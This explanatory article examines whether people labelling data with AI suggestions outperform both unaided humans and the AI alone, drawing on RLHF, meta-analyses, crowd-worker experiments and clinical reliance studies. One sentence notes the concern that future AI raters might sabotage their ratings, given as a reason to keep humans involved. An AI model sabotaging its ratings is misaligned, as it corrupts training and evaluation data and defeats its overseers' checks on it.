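# Complementary team performance as a test of AI-assisted human labelling

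## What complementary team performance measures

A person and an AI system achieve complementary team performance, or complementarity, when they do a task better together than either does alone. Researchers first used the idea to judge decisions that people make with a model's advice. It also seems to fit labelling, in which people attach judgments to pieces of data so that developers can use those judgments to train or test AI systems.

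In one common labelling job, an annotator reads a user's question and a chatbot's answer, then decides whether a particular sentence of the answer is accurate. The annotator may search the web, and also sees the verdict of a second model that has already run its own searches, such as "Inaccurate" with 65% confidence. The annotator can accept or override that verdict, and the final choice enters the dataset as the sentence's label. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this job at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using sentences that the company's Gemini models had written for users.

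Whether the on-screen verdict improves the labels depends on what they are compared with. They can be compared with labels from an annotator working without the verdict, or with labels from the second model working without the annotator, a comparison people forget more often.

### What the labels are for

Many human labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' instructions. Annotators then pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts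 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with a short formula. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula does not take into account whether A is actually the better answer. When an annotator picks the worse answer because a model recommended it, training therefore pushes the reward model to score that kind of answer higher. The push is strongest when the reward model had correctly scored the better answer much higher, because less probable choices change the scores more. Some newer methods do not use a separate reward model, but according to *Three Models of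 RLHF Annotation* (2026) they still train on human preference data, so the same errors can affect them.

Developers also use labels to evaluate models. To measure how often a model is right, they need a test set with an answer key, whose entries are called reference labels (or gold labels, golden labels or ground truth). People still do labelling work even though models have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs that crowd workers do for the company.

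Developers have two reasons to give annotators a model to consult. The first is that human judgments cost more. Lambert puts one human preference judgment at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and one judgment from a strong model at under a cent. The second is that people find it harder to check chatbots' answers as the questions get harder, as Jain and colleagues argue. A developer could instead rely entirely on an AI rater, a model that labels items with no human decision. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias, which can pass systematically into the trained model. Giving annotators a model to consult is an attempt to combine some of the advantages of human and AI labelling.

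*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of AI-assisted labelling. Annotators who labelled comparisons for training reward models could consult search engines, general chat assistants and specialised models for mathematics or code. For fact-checking they had to use a search engine, and for code they had to have a language model run the program and check it. The protocol forbade them to leave the label entirely to a model and made them responsible for the final judgment. Liu and colleagues still count the result as "human annotation".

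### Three conditions and a formula

To apply the test, a developer needs three sets of labels for the same items. Unaided labels come from people who have seen no model output about the item's correct label. The AI rater supplies a second set by itself. Assisted labels come from people who have seen a model's suggestion, evidence, critique or explanation. The developer then scores each set against the reference labels. The error of a set is its average loss over the $N$ items,

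$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat{y}_i,\,y_i)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the label under test, $y_i$ is the reference label, and the loss $\ell$ is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. (For a label on a numerical scale, $\ell$ can be the distance between them.) Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, write the condition for complementarity as

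$$L_{\text{team}}<\min(L_{\text{human}},\,L_{\text{AI}})$$

A team achieves complementary team performance only if its error is lower than either the human's or the AI's alone. A team that only equals its better member fails the test. The term comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

In an invented example, an annotator working alone labels 75 of 100 sentences correctly, the AI alone labels 85 correctly, and the annotator who can see the AI's verdict labels 82 correctly. The error rates are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.18. The team fails the test because its error rate is higher than the AI's, although the annotator labels seven more sentences correctly with the AI's help. Improving on the human alone is called augmentation, whether or not the team also beats the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*,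 draw the same distinction and call complementarity "human-AI synergy".

The three totals do not show how the team came to 82. Here is one way it could have happened.

| Who labels the item correctly when working alone | Items | Correct with both together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | 65 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 13 |
| Only the human | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

The complementarity region consists of the ten items that the AI gets wrong and the unaided human gets right. These are the only items on which the annotator's own knowledge can improve on the AI's labels. In the table, the annotator keeps the right answer on four of them and gives it up on six. Those six are cases of over-reliance, in which the annotator follows the AI when it is wrong and so does worse than unaided. On the twenty items that only the AI gets right, the annotator accepts the AI's verdict on thirteen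 and rejects it on seven. Those seven are cases of under-reliance, in which the annotator fails to follow the AI when it is right.

The result follows by subtraction. Compared with the AI, the team gains four items and loses seven, which leaves it three behind. Compared with the unaided annotator, it gains thirteen and loses six, which puts it seven ahead. (On only 100 items a deficit of three could easily be luck, so a real test needs many more.)

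Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance and under-reliance by splitting the items according to whether the AI was right. In the invented case, the AI is wrong on 15 items. The annotator gets 10 of those right unaided but only 4 when shown the AI's verdict. Over-reliance is this fall in accuracy, from 67% to 27%. On the 85 items where the AI is right, the assisted annotator still gets 7 wrong, an under-reliance rate of about 8%.

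Hemmer and colleagues also measure how much room there was to improve. They call this the complementarity potential, and it equals the number of errors the better individual makes, here 15. The team could avoid ten of those errors if the annotator always sided with whichever was right, the annotator or the AI. To avoid the other five, the two would have to work out answers together that neither had alone. The complementarity effect is the part of the potential that the team realises, here minus three. In the paper's own example, the AI errs on 13 of 25 items, the human on 15 and the team on 9, so the team passes with an effect of four, or 31% of the potential.

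### Why one comparison is not enough

The model's accuracy does not determine what annotators do with its verdicts. A developer in the invented case who looked only at the model's 85% accuracy would naturally expect a 75% accurate annotator using it to produce labels that are at least 85% correct. But if annotators keep the 65 items that both parties get right and stay wrong on the five that neither does, the team's score can be anything from 65 to 95, depending on how often they choose the correct label in the 30 disagreements.

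A developer who compared only assisted with unaided annotators would see a rise from 75 to 82 and call the tool a success, but could have had 85 by using the AI's labels without paying any annotators. The gap can be larger in real cases. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on spotting fake reviews in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 23.5 percentage points, but the team was still 12.4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

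Studies often don't measure the AI's performance alone, so they can't show whether the team outperforms both the human and the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, but only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. Across the whole set, combinations outperformed unaided humans by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171, they fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller group may differ from the rest in other ways, but a gain over humans is weak evidence of a gain over both humans and AI.

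Augmentation can still be the right thing to measure. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, nobody can choose to use the AI alone, so the useful question is whether to show people its suggestions. A developer may also want people in the process for reasons other than accuracy. Jain and colleagues, for example, mention that future AI raters might sabotage their ratings. Complementarity measures only whether the team labels more accurately than either the person or the AI would alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that this standard is relative. A team that is right 50% of the time meets it if its members are right 40% and 45% of the time on their own.

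Human and AI labelling can also be combined without showing anyone a suggestion. Routing, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization, sends each item to either a human or an AI rater, usually based on the AI's confidence. The AI labels the items on which its confidence is high, and people label the rest. Routing also produces one final label per item, so the same inequality applies. A perfect router would score 95 in the invented case. A real one does worse because low confidence is only a rough guide to which items the AI has wrong.

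Routing items to unaided annotators also avoids anchoring, in which a value or label seen first influences the judgment that follows. Anchoring can lead to over-reliance, but it also occurs when nobody can identify an error. An annotator who would have rated an answer 3 out of 5 for politeness may choose 4 after seeing a model's rating of 5, but counting that change as harm requires knowing that 3 was correct.

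### When the label is itself the standard

Most studies of AI-advised decisions have a correct answer to check each decision against. Bansal and colleagues used questions from the American law school admission test, each with four options and one correct answer that was fixed before any participant saw the question. Hemmer and colleagues allow the correct answer to be unknown at the time of the decision, as long as someone can determine it later. In both cases, $y_i$ in the formula does not depend on the people in the experiment.

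In labelling, $y_i$ is usually another label. Jain and colleagues used reference labels from high-quality human raters. This is tolerable for a factual sentence, because a more careful rater with more time can get closer to the fact behind the label. Preferences are harder because, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternative on the screen, not correct in any general sense. Jain and colleagues go further and describe human preferences as an area where humans are more accurate than AI by definition.

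If that is so, the inequality can become uninformative in two opposite ways. When the reference label is the annotator's own unaided choice, $L_{\text{human}}$ is zero and no team can pass. When it is the assisted label, $L_{\text{team}}$ is zero, and the team passes as long as the unaided annotator and the AI alone each make at least one mistake. The second arrangement is close to ordinary practice. Liu and colleagues used the labels from their tool-using annotators as the gold set for choosing between versions of their reward model. They also ran the finished models on seven public benchmarks, but those scores measure the reward models, not the annotators' accuracy. A subtler problem arises when the reference labels come from other annotators who saw the same suggestions, because the AI then gets credit for agreement that its own suggestions helped to produce.

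## What studies of AI-advised decisions have found

Experiments on AI-advised decisions use questions with known answers, so they can show how often teams achieve complementarity. On average, human-AI teams perform worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The exceptions follow a pattern that gives some idea of which labelling jobs are likely to pass the test.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

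By 2020 several research groups had reported that people make more accurate decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these studies and found that in every one the AI alone did better than the people and the AI together. In a study of house prices, for example, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, but the model's own estimates were off by $200,000.

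A very accurate AI leaves people few mistakes to correct, and people may well make the same mistakes themselves. To give complementarity a better chance, Bansal and colleagues measured how accurate people were without help, then picked test items on which the AI was about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative in one task, did the same for Amazon book reviews in another, and answered questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) in the third.

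In the main study, some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the researchers had adjusted the confidence to match how often the model was right. About 100 crowd workers completed each version of each task.

| Task | Items | AI alone | People alone (pilot) | Effect of showing the AI's answer and confidence (main study) |
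|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% | Accuracy rose from 82% to 89% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% | Accuracy rose by 2.2% of the unaided score |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 65% | 67% | Accuracy rose by 20.1% of the unaided score |

Every team passed the test, on all three tasks and with every kind of explanation. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence beat the AI by five percentage points and unaided people by seven. But the margin depends on which unaided people they are compared with. The pilot group had scored 87% on the same task, and using that score would cut the team's lead over the better of the AI and unaided people from five points to two.

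The researchers also designed the task to favour careful use of the AI. They left out ambiguous reviews and told participants after every item whether their answer was correct. They paid five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus of 50 cents for overall accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. Annotators seldom work under these conditions. If an item has no label yet, nobody can immediately tell the annotator whether the new one is right.

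### Why explanations made people agree with the AI

None of the explanations raised accuracy significantly above what people achieved with the AI's answer and confidence alone. On beer reviews, people were 88% accurate with the simplest explanation and 89% accurate without it.

For the reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that contributed most to the AI's answer. Another version also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, and an adaptive version did this only when the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89%. One of the researchers chose some highlights by hand, to see whether better explanations would help. For the LSAT questions, the researchers used short written arguments instead, because highlighting cannot show a logical contradiction.

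The overall scores combined two effects that roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A likely reason is that participants were given reasons to believe the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. For example, if a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, a reader who sees the opening highlighted may stop there and agree that the review is positive. For the LSAT questions, the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct options and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style.

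The AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, so it helps people identify likely errors in a way that explanations of this kind do not. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. The adaptive explanations used this by presenting arguments for both sides in the low-confidence cases. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out the right answers themselves, and they had no help in spotting the rare error that the AI made with high confidence.

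The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer there improved accuracy by 5% on the items that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to distrust the AI. In a sample of participants' descriptions of what they did, 30% of those who worked on book reviews had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. The book reviews also had fewer items that people found hard and the AI got right, which would explain why the AI's help raised accuracy by only 2.2%. For a large gain, the person and the AI therefore have to make their mistakes on different items as well as be equally accurate.

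On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the handmade adaptive explanations rated the AI's assistance useful, against 57% of those who saw only its confidence, yet the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate. For anyone designing a labelling tool, a survey of annotators would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring the accuracy of their labels. The position of the advice may also matter. Participants judging reviews mostly used the AI's answer as a starting point, whereas LSAT participants, who saw it in a separate panel, more often used it to check an answer they had already reached. Bansal and colleagues warn that advice shown first can cause anchoring. They suggest showing it after the person has answered, but this would reduce the time the AI could save.

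### The average over 106 experiments

A single experiment cannot show how often human-AI teams succeed in general. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review covers 106 experiments and 370 comparisons from 74 papers, selected from 5,126.

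These experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in average performance as a multiple of how much scores normally vary:

$$g=J\times\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}}-\bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average score and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores spread around their group's average. $J$ is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. On the beer reviews, the team averaged 0.89 (standard deviation 0.05) and unaided people averaged 0.82 (standard deviation 0.09). The pooled standard deviation is about 0.073, so the difference of 0.07 gives a $g$ of roughly 0.96. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

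The baseline is either people alone or the better of the two parties.

| Comparison | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better party, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better party, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better party, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
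| Against the better party, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The AI's help made people considerably better. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.64 puts the average assisted person above about 74% of unaided people. Even so, the person or the AI, whichever was better alone, did better on average than the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers are more likely to publish gains over unaided people, so 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two, and a bias towards publishing good results would have made that loss look smaller.

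The most important rows for labelling are the two that separate the experiments by who was better alone. Teams gained where people were better and lost where the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment from Cabrera and colleagues' *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Participants saw the AI's prediction and, in some cases, a description of how accurate it was on items of that type. One task was to detect fake hotel reviews, and another was to name the bird in a photograph. The AI was 73% accurate in both.

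| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who tossed a coin on every item to choose between their own answer and the AI's would score halfway between the two accuracies, which is 64% on hotel reviews and 77% on birds. Both teams scored higher than that, so people used the advice with some judgment in both tasks. To outperform the AI, a team had to exceed the coin-toss score by more than nine points on hotel reviews and more than four on birds. The actual margins were five and thirteen points, so only the bird team outperformed the AI.

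Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. Someone who tells fake reviews from real ones with 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing, is unlikely to notice when the AI misjudges one. A simpler explanation could also be true. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People who distrust the advice can fall back on their own answer, which is safe only when their own answers are better than the AI's. Average scores from each experiment cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

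The type of task also mattered. In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average effect for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two types is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation allows a more natural division of work, in which a person supplies the idea and the AI fills in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative or positive.

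Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference across the experiments. The overall average is a poor guide to any particular tool, because almost all the variation between results (I² = 97.7%) reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and most were not generative. But the 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks. Crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, and teams that divided the work did better against both baselines. The researchers treat these subgroup comparisons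 as exploratory because they did not correct for multiple comparisons and the characteristics overlap from study to study.

In the newer studies, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people. This need not contradict the LSAT and beer results. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if it also makes them accept the AI's mistakes.

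### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the 2024 average understates what teams can achieve. People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was right. Berger and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer during the task. In the typical study, people completed about 30 items in a single session, without practice or feedback.

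Studies with feedback had an average $g$ of 0.12 against the better party, while those without it had −0.17. When the AI explained its answers, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. When it gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The proposed reason is that feedback lets people check explanations against results and gradually learn which kinds of explanation go with correct answers.

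This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons and is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for each characteristic recorded by Vaccaro and colleagues one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same.

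According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, 36 of the 98 comparisons with feedback came from the beer, book and LSAT tasks in one of the 10 studies, by Bansal and colleagues. They had chosen the items for those tasks so that the AI would be no better than the people, which makes complementarity easier to reach with or without feedback. They gave all participants feedback and randomly assigned whether each saw explanations, and the explanations added nothing. Feedback may still have allowed all those teams to succeed, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that explanations become helpful once people have feedback.

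In three studies that published their results item by item, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards a better-performing AI as they went along, provided that the task gave them informative signals to learn from. Averages over a whole session mix early items with later ones, so they could understate what experienced users achieve. Annotators who label thousands of items have far more time to learn than someone who labels 30, but they will not learn much from the extra practice unless someone tells them which of their labels were wrong.

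### Whether people had enough information

Participants can learn how far to trust an AI from feedback, or researchers can tell them what they need to know. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many studies do not provide this information. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition.

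Their standard comes from decision theory. A participant doesn't know the true state of the world, written $\theta$, but sees some information about it, such as an AI's prediction. That information gives each possible state a probability $q(\theta)$. If $S(a,\theta)$ is the score for taking action $a$ when the state is $\theta$, the best action is

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\theta}q(\theta)\,S(a,\theta)$$

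The action $a^{*}$ has the highest expected score, but it may still turn out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gave a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. An experiment cannot show that people decide badly unless an ideally rational participant could have worked out $a^{*}$ from the same information.

Hullman and colleagues describe an imagined experiment on booking flights. Participants see details of a flight and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, and they lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that is on time. Nobody tells them how common delays are or whether their earlier choices were right.

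Participants who don't know how common delays are cannot work out how to respond to the AI's warning, however carefully they think. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate on both delayed and punctual flights, and the participant has only its prediction to go on. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, the AI correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 others. Only 8 of its 26 warnings (31%) are right, so the best response to a warning is to book anyway. If 50 flights in 100 are delayed, 40 of its 50 warnings are right, and the best response is not to book. The AI's confidence score might have provided the missing information, but it is unclear in the imagined experiment whether the score refers to this particular prediction or to flights of this kind in general.

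A researcher who saw participants follow wrong warnings might call it over-reliance, when the participants had made a reasonable guess about how common delays were. Hullman and colleagues distinguish several ways people can still go wrong once they have enough information. They may have the wrong idea of how common each outcome is, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or hold the right belief but choose the wrong action.

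The objection is strong against claims about human bias but weaker against the totals in the complementarity test, which compare how often each party was right. If a team scored 69% and the AI 73%, the AI was more accurate under those conditions, whatever the participants knew. The objection does change the likely remedy. A developer who blames careless annotators might replace them or add warnings, when it would be more useful to tell annotators how often the AI's verdicts are wrong on each kind of item.

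### What a pass leaves out

Passing a complementarity test gives a developer limited information, even if the experiment is sound. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity is a yes-or-no result. A team passes whether it beats its better member by one item in a thousand or halves the errors. The result is also available only once somebody has the correct answers, so an annotator cannot use it to decide whether to accept the AI's verdict on the current item. Researchers know little about whether a team that passes would still pass after the model is updated or people change how they use it. A team can also pass overall while failing on part of the data. For example, a labelling team could do worse than the AI on Swahili text and still pass because it did better on English.

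Cost is missing too. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting it. If $\Delta$ is the reduction in error compared with the better party and $c$ is the cost of the interaction, the net gain is

$$\Delta_{\text{net}}=\Delta-\lambda c$$

The number $\lambda$ is the improvement an organisation requires for each unit of cost. Suppose an AI mislabels 150 of 1,000 sentences, while annotators who see its verdicts mislabel 120 and spend a minute on each sentence. The team passes the test, but each avoided error takes about 33 minutes of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the labels are for. The time may be easier to justify for a small test set than for a large training set, because one wrong label in a test set affects the measured accuracy of every model tested on it.

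Ferrario and colleagues propose treating complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence about training, monitoring and the conditions in which the AI has been shown to work. They describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree and improve on each other only slightly. Every additional check takes the examiner's time and needs documentation that will survive cross-examination, so the laboratory sensibly does not try to maximise complementarity. They also note that no team can outperform an AI that makes no errors, so every such team would fail the test, even though a person who accepted all of that AI's answers would be perfectly reliable. Failing the test will therefore become less informative about the quality of annotators' work as AI raters improve.

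### What this predicts for labelling

Most labelling resembles the less favourable cases. Annotators usually choose from a fixed set of labels, which makes it a decision task, and they make the final choice themselves. AI alone now tends to be more accurate than people on such tasks. Many annotators are crowd workers, who have few chances to learn which of their labels were wrong. Annotators who see a model's suggestions will therefore probably produce better labels than they would unaided, but worse labels than the model would alone.

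The prediction fits fact-checking better than preference labelling, where it may be unclear whether the human or the AI is more accurate. Results also vary so much between experiments that a developer should treat the prediction as a starting assumption and test it on the particular job.

Whether people or the AI are more accurate can also vary from item to item within a dataset, so developers could divide the items between them instead of showing people the AI's suggestions on every item. Bansal and colleagues' AI got 24 right on the 25 beer reviews where it was more confident. On the other 25 it got 18 right, or 72%, while unaided people averaged 82% over the whole set. If people had also scored 82% on those 25 reviews, assigning them to unaided people and the rest to the AI would have produced about 89% accuracy. That matches the score of people who saw the AI's answer and confidence on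 every review, with half the human work. People may have scored lower on those 25, since reviews that are hard for a model may also be hard for people, but a developer with a small set of reliable reference labels could check this before building an assistant.

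## How final answers were reached in seven clinical studies

Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI can both leave a team less accurate than the AI alone, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes the two using three answers for every case in seven studies: the diagnosis a clinician made alone, the AI's answer, and the clinician's final diagnosis after seeing that answer.

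### Eight reliance patterns

A reliance pattern is a three-digit code that shows, in order, whether the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 011 means the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the clinician gave the right final answer.

The table gives the counts for two of the studies. In one, radiologists looked for abnormalities in knee MRI scans. In the other, called UCEIS after a severity index, clinicians used endoscopic examinations of the bowel to judge how active ulcerative colitis was.

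| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | UCEIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right and the clinician stayed right | 947 | 2,933 |
| 000 | Both were wrong and the clinician stayed wrong | 82 | 182 |
| 101 | The clinician kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 202 | 494 |
| 010 | The clinician kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 238 | 345 |
| 011 | The clinician switched to the AI's right answer | 46 | 174 |
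| 100 | The clinician switched to the AI's wrong answer | 21 | 141 |
| 001 | Both were wrong but the clinician ended up right | 1 | 52 |
| 110 | Both were right but the clinician ended up wrong | 11 | 15 |
| Total | | 1,548 | 4,336 |

These counts give all three accuracy scores. In the MRI study, the patterns that begin with 1 add up to 1,181, so the radiologists alone were 76% accurate. The patterns with 1 in the middle add up to 1,242 for the AI (80%), and those that end in 1 add up to 1,196 for the team (77%).

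### Why a team needs two kinds of correction

Suppose that clinicians change their answer only when the AI disagrees with them. If there are just two possible answers, patterns 001 and 110 then never occur. The team's right answers are the cases in 111, 101 and 011, and the AI's are the cases in 111, 011 and 010. Subtracting one from the other removes the patterns they share:

$$\text{team}-\text{AI}=n_{101}-n_{010}$$

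Here $n_{101}$ is the number of cases with pattern 101, and so on. The clinicians' first answers were right in 111, 101, 100 and (if it occurs) 110, so the same subtraction gives

$$\text{team}-\text{human}=n_{011}-n_{100}$$

The team beats the AI only if 101 is more frequent than 010, meaning that when clinicians overrule the AI, they are right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction. The team beats the unaided clinicians only if 011 is more frequent than 100, meaning that when clinicians give way to the AI, the AI is right more often than wrong. This condition is called Algorithmic Correction. Complementarity means beating both the AI and the unaided clinicians, so it occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

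If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, only Human Correction needs checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the clinicians. If the clinicians are more accurate, only Algorithmic Correction needs checking.

Real clinicians do sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with. Every 001 gives the team a right answer that neither party had, and every 110 loses one that both had. Including these cases gives the general condition, which is Theorem 4 in the paper. A team achieves complementarity exactly when

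$$n_{101}-n_{010}>n_{110}-n_{001}$$

$$n_{011}-n_{100}>n_{110}-n_{001}$$

The theorem holds for any set of counts, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful because it shows where a team gained and lost, but it does not explain why people keep or change their answers.

### Knee MRI and UCEIS compared

In the MRI study, Human Correction failed. The radiologists overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, which left the team with 36 fewer right answers than the AI. They lost a net ten more by changing answers that the AI agreed with, so the team finished 46 behind. Algorithmic Correction held, because the radiologists switched to the AI's answer correctly 46 times and wrongly 21 times. After the same loss of ten, though, the team had only 15 more right answers than the unaided radiologists.

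These radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the AI, so they weren't deferring too much. They kept it in 91% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 84% of the cases where the reverse was true. Telling them to be more sceptical of the AI could have prevented at most the 21 errors in which they gave up a correct answer (pattern 100), and might well have added to the 238 in which they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right (pattern 010).

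In the UCEIS study, the clinicians were 83% accurate alone, the AI 80% and the team 84%. Human Correction held by 494 to 345 and Algorithmic Correction by 174 to 141. The clinicians changed their minds more readily than the radiologists in the MRI study. They gave up a right answer in 22% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, compared with 9% in the MRI study, but they also accepted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it rightly contradicted them, compared with 16%. They still rejected about two-thirds of the AI's correct advice, so a team can achieve complementarity without using advice very well.

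The UCEIS team got 70 more cases right than the clinicians had alone. Switching to the AI's answer accounts for a net 33 of these. The other 37 come from cases where the clinician and the AI were both wrong or both right at the start. If the judgment had only two possible answers, the clinician and the AI had given the same answer in these cases, so the AI's answer probably didn't prompt the change. The clinicians may have done better on a second look. This could also explain some changes in the other patterns, but the counts can't show whether it does, because they include nobody who reconsidered a case without seeing the AI's answer.

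### Which teams passed

Three of the seven teams achieved complementarity.

| Study | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | 101 against 010 | 011 against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 to 238 | 46 to 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 to 102 | 71 to 12 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 to 649 | 376 to 75 |
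| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 to 350 | 184 to 61 |
| UCEIS, endoscopy | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 to 345 | 174 to 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 to 9 | 38 to 5 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 to 251 | 827 to 540 |

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their meta-analysis. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies, while Human Correction failed only in the four where the AI was more accurate.

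Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts don't support that explanation very well. In the four studies that failed, clinicians who had the right answer kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. In the colorectal study, which passed, they kept it only 64% of the time.

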